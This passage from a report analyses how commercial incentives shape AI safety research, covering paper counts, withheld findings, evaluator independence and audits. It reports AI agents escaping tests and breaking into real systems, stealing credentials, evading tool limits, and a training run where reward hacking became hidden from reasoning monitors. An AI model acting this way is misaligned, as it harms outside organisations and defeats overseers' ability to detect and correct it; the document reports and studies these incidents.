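| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gain power | 3 |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
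| Safety by design: alternatives to current methods that might be safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms: models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Control: preventing harm even if a model has aims its developer doesn't want | 0 |

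Human feedback was the subject of 39% of the papers, interpretability of 24% and robustness of 13%. Interpretability ranks high largely because of Anthropic, which accounted for 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in another version of the count, with 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any general commercial incentive.

Companies may have studied a topic even where the table shows zero papers. DeepMind had a team working on multi-agent problems and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate. The search missed such work when, for example, the title lacked the right keywords or the first author came from elsewhere. Unlearning had no papers in the smaller count and two in the larger one. Delaney and colleagues also left out research on reducing risks from systems already in use, so their figures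 can't show whether companies neglect it.

### Why companies study robustness

Some company research never appears in print, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how much each kind of research would benefit a company. Robustness does well on all three of the incentives they named:

- **Reputation:** When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, the chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users. A more robust system would have spared Microsoft the embarrassment.
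- **Regulation:** Surgical robots and driverless cars have to be extremely reliable, and regulators may require their makers to prove that they can handle any plausible situation.
- **Usefulness:** A robust system may do slightly worse at its best, because it is more cautious. But customers can use it for work where mistakes are expensive, which opens new markets.

Companies may therefore do more of this work than ten papers suggest. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because a published defence can help attackers get round it.

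Companies have less incentive to study multi-agent safety. If AI agents from two companies interact and cause a loss that neither would have caused alone, it may be unclear whom to blame, so reputation and regulation give each company little reason to prevent it. The same is true of harms that nobody can trace to a product. Research on model organisms can even increase a company's legal risk. If a company has produced deceptive behaviour in its own laboratory, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when a product later deceives somebody.

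These are judgments rather than measurements, and the three incentives don't fully determine the forecasts that Delaney and colleagues drew from them. Control had no papers, little publicity value and no supporting regulation, yet they expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. They expected multi-agent safety to remain neglected, even though it would be useful to companies that sell agents. Their analysis also left out the values of founders and staff, although concern about AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies.

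### How the forecast has held up

Delaney and colleagues thought companies would probably continue to neglect multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The evidence up to 2025 fits the prediction about multi-agent safety. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any safety research on AI agents from the five companies they followed up to March 2025, although products using agents were booming. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that 19 of 2,182 conference papers on safety from 2020 to 2025 were mainly about multi-agent safety.

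Company research on model organisms is harder to judge. Silva and Oduro counted only three conference papers on them, but they did not separate companies from universities, and they left out work that companies publish on their own websites. Their count therefore doesn't show that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered this kind of study, has stopped doing it. Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue whatever its incentives.

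The category in the conference count closest to safety by design is agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and intelligence precisely. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the number of papers on it barely changed, from about six to about eight, while the rest of the field grew.

The expected growth in control and related work seems to have happened. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026. The institute describes interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning as dominant approaches, though the experts objected that "detection is not prevention". The index credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and mentions Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring. Monitoring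 a model in case it works against its developer is a form of control. The experts graded practices and promises as well as research, so their assessment is only a rough check on a forecast about papers.

### Before release and after it

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect post-deployment research. Unlike pre-deployment research, which tests a model under laboratory conditions before release, this work examines a system in real use, including its users, logs and incidents.

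Laboratory tests of a model may not show how it behaves in use. Suppose a company asks its model thousands of single questions about medicines and finds that it never recommends a dangerous dose. A pharmacy chain then builds an app on the model, with its own instructions and a product database but without some of the filters that protect the company's own chatbot. Some customers return to the same conversation for weeks. The company's tests covered none of these conditions, and Strauss and colleagues report that there is little or no published research on how many outside developers install safeguards or how well these work.

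They wanted to see which stage researchers study, so they took papers with "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or similar terms in the title or abstract. About half of these contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "robustness". They used an OpenAI model to check whether each match was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 of the original 9,439 papers. They also used the model to sort these into eight categories.

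On this measure, safety accounted for 16% of companies' papers and 12% of academic ones. Companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the parts of a product that catch harmful messages whatever the model does.

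The definitions account for some of this result. Strauss and colleagues classed alignment as pre-deployment and included deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score used to train a model) in it. They also put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion there, although these failures affect users. A study that found a fault in real conversations and then retrained the model to remove it could also count as pre-deployment.

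Two language models estimated what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with real use. Their estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, and many papers were hard to classify. The share was roughly the same for companies and universities, perhaps because universities lack usage logs.

The Future of Life Institute, which has nothing to sell, has had similar trouble. It wanted to grade companies on current harms but relied largely on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. It acknowledges that this probably understates the damage, because psychosis, self-harm and the loss of independent thinking are difficult to measure, trace to a chatbot and compare between companies.

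### What lies behind 4% and 6%

In the keyword search described earlier, Strauss and colleagues linked 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of academic papers (217) to high-risk subjects. At the academic rate, the five companies would have published about 93 such papers, or about 26 more in just over five years. Even then, 94% of their papers would have contained none of the keywords.

The totals hide larger differences between subjects. This table converts the published counts into papers per 1,000:

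| Subject of the search | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Influence on behaviour, including sycophancy | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the academic rate, but on medicine and misinformation at less than half the academic rate. Without accuracy, the shares would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. The numbers are small, but the pattern roughly fits commercial incentives. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes faulty code, and may stop paying for it. Misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. Medicine and finance fit this explanation less well, since hospitals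 and banks are valuable customers and would want reliable systems.

Keyword matching makes all these figures uncertain. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract counted towards finance, including one that used a model to predict share prices and did not examine how it might fail. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones also counted as safety research, or roughly 8 papers out of 45 and 16 out of 62. The searches could also miss relevant work. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a study of chatbots giving patients the wrong dose if the abstract contained none of them. A different word list could easily close a gap of 26 papers or double it.

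The collection also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues did not gather papers from Meta's website, and they seem to have missed the final version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

Strauss and colleagues say in the summary of their working paper that attention to problems such as bias has declined as commercial pressures and worries about existential risk have taken precedence. Either cause could explain the counts they report, because alignment research makes products more pleasant to use and also appeals to people who fear losing control of AI.

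### What the leading conferences accept

Silva and Oduro took a much larger sample and asked whether research on AI safety deals with harm to Black people. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society.

A language model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases, and found 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model judged how central safety was to each one, which left 2,182. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

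Three topics make up 72% of these safety papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming (19%), in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, and alignment training (18%). Over time, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, testing and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this with the spread of chatbots. The 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, but the direction of the change fits the view that products can draw research towards hostile inputs.

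Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, which is fewer than one might expect given the concern about existential risk that Strauss and colleagues describe. But many people who work on interpretability or alignment share that concern, so a paper's topic is a poor guide to its author's motives.

Silva and Oduro also recorded what sort of method or evidence each abstract mentioned. A paper could have more than one.

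| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 0.8% is about 17 papers in six years. Other papers may have used data from real products without saying so in the abstract. The count also excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. These exclusions could greatly affect the figure, because companies hold most of the logs and often publish outside conferences.

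Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions usually put social bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and found only three that described racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others, published as ethics, showed that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English.

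To test the sorting, Silva and Oduro repeated it on samples with a model from another company. For the decision about whether a paper's concern was central enough to count, the two models agreed 85% of the time. Most papers passed, however, so the models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ of 0.46 means that the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. It also implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 72%. One of the researchers examined 34 disagreements over this decision and sided with the original model in 29. The total of 2,182 is a reasonable estimate, but a different model could have produced a noticeably different total.

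### Three meanings of safety

All three counts found a lot of work on training models to behave as intended and little on how AI systems affect one another. Strauss and colleagues, and Silva and Oduro, also found little research on systems in real use, which Delaney and colleagues did not try to measure. None of the three groups sorted papers by how rare a failure was or how much harm it did. The closest category, robustness in Delaney and colleagues' count, combines unusual situations with deliberate attacks.

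The percentages are shares of different sets of papers. Robustness made up 13% of company papers on safety, high-risk subjects made up 4% of company papers on generative AI, and safety made up 6.4% of all papers accepted at ten conferences in 2025. The last figure combines universities and companies, so it can't show what either group chose to study.

The definitions differ even more. Under the published rules, four kinds of paper would probably end up as follows:

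| Subject of the paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules | Robustness | Safety | Safety |
| Chatbots inventing facts | Honesty | Safety | Reliability, not safety |
| Racial bias in a chatbot's answers | Left out | Safety | Ethics, not safety |
| A tumour detector that fails on a new scanner | Left out | Usually left out | Reliability, not safety |

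Researchers on distribution shift have studied failures like the tumour detector's for years, but their work would not normally be included as safety research in any of the three counts. The 2,182 safety papers are therefore only part of the research on making machine learning dependable.

The definition of safety can greatly change which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences using a broader definition, which included robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the papers classed as safety in their own collection, but their first screening had put only 27% of these under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

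## What do companies keep out of print, and what do they disclose?

Any count of company papers leaves out the studies that companies finished but kept private, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. Staff and journalists have made some of them public. Companies have also published failures of their own that no outsider had noticed.

### Four reasons to withhold a finding

A company may hold back a finding to protect a trade secret, to avoid liability, to preserve its reputation or to keep a dangerous method from people who would use it. Each reason applies to different failures, some of which are much easier than others for outsiders to discover.

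| Reason | Failures likely to go unpublished | Who else could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Faults that come from how the company trains its models, such as a reward that a model learns to exploit | Hardly anyone outside the company |
| Liability | Harm to users that the company knew about, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm | Families, doctors and courts, if they can get the conversations |
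| Reputation | Tests in which the company's product does worse than a rival's | Anyone who can use both products |
| Danger of misuse | Attacks that get past a model's safeguards | Security researchers and attackers |

Liability can also keep a company from starting a study, since the company might have to pay for any failure it finds.

The danger of misuse is often a good reason to keep an attack secret, because anyone can copy a published attack the day it appears. But it rarely justifies complete silence, because a company can usually fix the weakness first, then publish how often the attack worked without explaining how to carry it out.

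### Google's disputes over papers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had helped to expose bias in commercial face recognition, co-led Google's AI ethics team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, warned that training large language models used a great deal of energy, that the training text was too vast for anyone to check for bias, and that fluent output could mislead readers. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

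Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

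The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, largely because of the dispute. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens to papers whose authors give way quietly. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on content recommendation. The harms of recommendation systems fall mostly on users. Google later told its staff that it would revise the review process.

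The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting, and some said that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The same employee said it had blocked a second paper, which revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it published hundreds of papers a year and that its new rules preserved researchers' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses.

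Stricter vetting would help explain the fall in DeepMind's papers that Strauss and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024. The six-month wait seems meant to protect trade secrets, which would delay papers on successes as well as failures. The only sign that DeepMind treated bad news differently is one employee's account of the Gemini paper, since the other blocked paper would have embarrassed a competitor.

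A company may test a model without publishing the results at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised governments it would publish such information. Google said it had tested the model before release, and it published a card in April.

### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

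*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Its four sources were anonymous, but Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI said it had hired its first chief economist and broadened its economic research.

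Job losses can happen when a model works perfectly, so this case doesn't involve a hidden technical failure. It is still relevant because the harm falls almost entirely on people outside OpenAI, and a paper predicting large losses could lead to regulation.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share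 models.

Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that they feared the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say precisely what the researchers had done.

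Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have enforced a real confidentiality rule that also restricted what an evaluator could learn. The firings didn't keep the break-in secret, because METR had already published a detailed report on it in late August. But they may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Who decides what an evaluator publishes?

Outside evaluators can publish findings that a company would rather keep private, but they usually need the company's permission to see anything that ordinary users can't. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied mainly on two people familiar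 with the talks, both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. These measures would protect secrets without giving a company power over the findings. Editing out secrets is harder to do without affecting the findings because, as another of Reuters' sources explained, the details that a company considers secret can also show how risky a model is.

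Suppose an evaluator finds that a model cheats because of one unusual step in its training. If the company removes the description of that step, readers learn that the model cheats but can't tell whether other companies' models have the same fault.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Stan also mentions a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without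 the laboratories' consent. If that is correct, some evaluators already have more freedom than the companies were offering others in early October.

OpenAI's rule about large cuts is a modest but useful protection, since readers who know something is missing can ask about it. Anthropic's right to approve new firms matters more than it may seem, because the market for such work is young. Anthropic's first evaluator based inside the company is Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty, although it has said that evaluation shouldn't work this way.

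A government body is less dependent on the companies. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a failure of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before the company published its own analysis. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

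AISI still needs companies to give it their models. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The timing alone can't establish that this was punishment for the August report, and in October Anthropic published its analysis alongside an independent one from AISI. Whatever the motive, a company that refuses access prevents AISI from producing findings, so it has no need to edit them.

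### Failures that companies chose to reveal

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In one test, 15 real systems installed a software package from Claude in the hour or so that it was available. One of these systems was a security company's malware scanner, through which Claude obtained and used the company's credentials. In another test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

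Anthropic had found these three cases by searching about 141,000 test records, but the search missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August, in an overlooked set of records, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then checked 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Even a company that wants to disclose its failures may not know about all of them, and in this case preparing evidence for an outside organization revealed one it had missed.

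A third disclosure followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a token or a fee that protected some data
- using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-reading tool

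Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, but without the names, outsiders will find it hard to check Anthropic's judgment that the effects were minimal.

The public does know about one victim. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the city's police about the tip on 7 October, two days before publishing. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

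These disclosures brought Anthropic criticism that it could have avoided, at least for a while, by saying nothing. They are strong evidence that companies don't always bury embarrassing failures. Silence was also risky, because Anthropic had to warn the affected organisations, and any of them could have gone to a journalist. Anthropic also presents itself as safety-minded and may gain trust by being open. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mentions a more cynical reading, that AI leaders stress the dangers to appear to be the only people who can deal with them.

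Google had less to lose by disclosing its example. Developers can sometimes catch a model reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high training score) by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. Google discovered that it had accidentally penalised signs of reward hacking in this reasoning during one training run. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cited this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

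Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the hacking less visible.

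The finding is useful to every company that monitors its models this way, including Google's rivals. But the run was small and was not part of any product, so no customer had a reason to complain. A company would need more courage to publish the same finding about a model that millions of people use.

Anthropic's and Google's disclosures also both concern failures that a program can find by searching records for web addresses or counting words about hacking. It would be much harder to search the same records for users who had gradually stopped seeing their friends.

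### What a missing paper can mean

A missing paper may mean that a company never did the study, that it found a problem and kept it quiet, or that it looked and found no problem (a null result). Suppose companies could study 100 possible failures, and they study 40 and find a serious problem in 20. If they publish four of the worrying results and ten of the reassuring ones, 86 of the possible failures will have no published result. Of those 86, companies never studied 60, found a serious problem in 16, and found no serious problem in 10.

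| What happened | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| No study | 60 |
| Problem found, nothing published | 16 |
| No problem found, nothing published | 10 |
| Paper published | 14 |

An outsider sees 14 papers and 86 gaps, and cannot tell which 16 gaps conceal a known problem. The papers are also misleading, because only 29% of them report a problem, although half of the studies found one. If the companies stopped publishing bad news, the number of papers would fall only from 14 to ten, which an outsider could easily mistake for a change in research interests.

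An unpublished null result isn't necessarily suspicious, because reviewers often find null results dull. Null results can also be weaker evidence than they sound. If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, it rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the rule of three).

Drug trials show how much a regulator can see that journal readers cannot. American drug companies must register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results if they want to use them to support a drug's approval. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the published papers. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. Anyone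 who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

No comparable file exists for tests of AI models, so nobody can calculate the same percentages. Accident investigators can obtain company records, as the NTSB did with Uber, but only for failures that have already caused visible harm.

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents. Tobacco companies concealed evidence about smoking for decades, and the public learned much of what they knew from documents that came out in lawsuits in the 1990s. Hiscott compares AI companies with tobacco companies, but notes that some AI leaders openly discuss the risks of their technology. A more recent lawsuit involves Meta, whose social networks use machine learning to choose what people see. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts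 that were suing the company. The districts alleged that Meta had dropped a 2020 study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed.

Both sides agree in the filings that there was a study. Judging whether Meta had a sound scientific reason to stop it would require the study's design and the messages in which managers discussed it. Plaintiffs choose the documents that help their case, and a settlement may keep the rest sealed.

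Staff can say whether a study took place and who stopped it, often years before a court could. But they may know only their own part, and people who have just lost a job may assume the worst about their employer's motives. Testimony is more convincing when several people independently give the same account, or when drafts and messages support it. Fewer employees speak if they expect to lose their jobs for talking to outsiders.

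Hiscott proposes that developers register their models with a public body and document behaviour that suggests a risk. Requiring companies to register each safety study before seeing its results, as drug companies do with trials, would help outsiders even more, because they could tell whether a company never ran a study or ran it and didn't publish it. Companies would still decide which studies to begin, so they could avoid any whose results they feared.

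## Are commercial incentives the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

At least five other explanations could account for the neglect of rare, serious failures. Each leads to a prediction that the commercial explanation does not, and in a few cases a change in publicity, rules or funding lets us partly test it.

### Convenience, habit and timing

Averages are easier to measure than rare failures, and easier to prove theorems about. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers any model that researchers choose before seeing the test data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its measured error rate R̂ on m random examples is close to its true error rate R:

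|R̂ − R| ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)]

With 10,000 random test examples, a model's measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate with at least 95% probability, whatever the task. No such guarantee exists for the worst input, because a random sample can miss it. To get the same precision for a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000, researchers need 10,000 examples of it, or about 100 million random inputs.

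A researcher with nothing to sell would also prefer the average score. If convenience is the cause, unusual failures should be neglected even where there is no product, and should attract many papers once they become easy to score. Both have happened. Academics built the UCI collection and used it to publish small gains in accuracy, and adversarial examples attracted thousands of papers although few customers had asked for protection. But convenience can't easily explain why companies published on accuracy at twice the academic rate and on misinformation at a third of the academic rate, since both groups can use the same scores.

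Government funders may instead have created the habit of reporting average scores. DARPA wanted scores to justify its grants, and researchers learned to supply them. If this explanation is right, average scores should appear wherever the government paid for research, with or without a market. It is probably the best explanation of how the practice began. It explains less about the years since 2012, when companies have supplied most of the largest models, unless researchers kept the habit after the original reason for it was gone.

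Rare failures may also have mattered little until average performance was good. If a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong, no hospital will use it for prescriptions, so its rarest mistakes harm nobody. Once it gets 3% wrong, hospitals may buy it and those mistakes become dangerous. On this view, the neglect was sensible and temporary, and research on rare failures should grow in every field as average scores level off. The growth of safety papers at leading conferences and the cycle that language researchers described to Gururaja and colleagues are both consistent with this view.

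Two cases don't fit the explanation that researchers study these failures only once systems work well. AT&T's check reader handled only half of all checks, yet its developers already worried about misreadings because they would cost a bank money. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, a year after AlexNet, when image classifiers still made plenty of ordinary mistakes. The explanation is also partly commercial, since companies decide when a system is good enough to sell.

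Finally, outsiders may want to study failures in real use but lack the data. If that were the main obstacle, companies should devote a much larger share of their papers to real use than universities do. Strauss and colleagues found that the shares were roughly equal, although companies may have done such work without publishing it. If lack of data were the main obstacle, new data should also quickly lead to new research, and an American rule on crash reports makes it possible to check this.

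### Different communities, different dangers

The remaining alternative explanation is that researchers study what they believe to be dangerous. If so, groups with different beliefs about danger should study different failures even when they face the same companies and products, and some research should address dangers that no customer has encountered.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier collection of published work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Some concerns appeared almost entirely in one set:

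| Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|
| Racial disparities | Catastrophic risks |
| No way to appeal an automated decision | Errors on unfamiliar inputs |
| Software that manages workers | AI agents that collude |
| Collecting data without consent | Tampering with an agent's reward signal |
| Unequal environmental damage | AI that repeatedly improves itself |

Safety and ethics researchers both studied distribution shift, but safety researchers looked at how far a model's performance drops on new data, while ethics researchers looked at whether the model stays fair. Flattering chatbots also concern both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include sycophancy in their list of safety risks and emotional over-reliance on AI in their ethics list.

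The ethics and safety fields rarely discuss each other's work. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. A language model classified 95.4% of all the papers as either ignoring the other field's positions or touching on them only in passing. That figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers' own ratings of 272 papers agreed only modestly with the model's until they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

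Commercial incentives don't easily explain papers on colluding agents or on life after human-level AI arrives, since these topics have few obvious customers. Researchers' convictions explain them better. But choosing papers by conference and laboratory guarantees some difference between the sets of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine who paid for the work, and they acknowledge that funding may be a main cause of hostility between the fields. People may also choose a field because it has jobs, then adopt its convictions.

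### Gender Shades

The audit of face-analysis software mentioned earlier is the clearest case of products changing after a change in publicity. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing collections of test photographs. As with the speech recordings in TIMIT, a program could do badly on the smaller group and still score well.

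Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a more balanced set of faces from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries. They used it to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. In December 2017 they sent the companies the results without company names, and in February 2018 they published the names.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the original audit in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

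| Company | Named in the first audit? | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |

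IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about six months. As with Uber's software, the speed suggests that technical difficulty had not held the companies back. Every named company's overall error rate also fell, so better performance for darker-skinned women had already been in their commercial interest. The companies may have overlooked this because the usual test sets contained so few darker-skinned women.

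The comparison was not a randomized experiment, and without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much those two had improved. The named companies might also have been planning updates anyway. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the unnamed companies' errors on darker-skinned women in 2018 were similar to the named companies' errors a year earlier. This evidence makes it likely that the audit caused at least part of the improvement.

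IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, instead of 17%, but it counted only the answers to which its program assigned more than 99% confidence. That would be reasonable for a product that passed the other faces to a person, though a customer would also need to know how many faces it passed on.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company can fix the failure that an audit publicised and leave a related one that could lead to a wrongful arrest.

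Raji and Buolamwini's results show that publicity can get a company to work on a neglected failure. They measured only products, so we can't tell from their results whether academics changed their topics too.

### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible.

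NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why existing rules weren't enough. Companies had to report a death only if somebody alleged a defect, the reports arrived quarterly, and they did not identify which cars had the technology.

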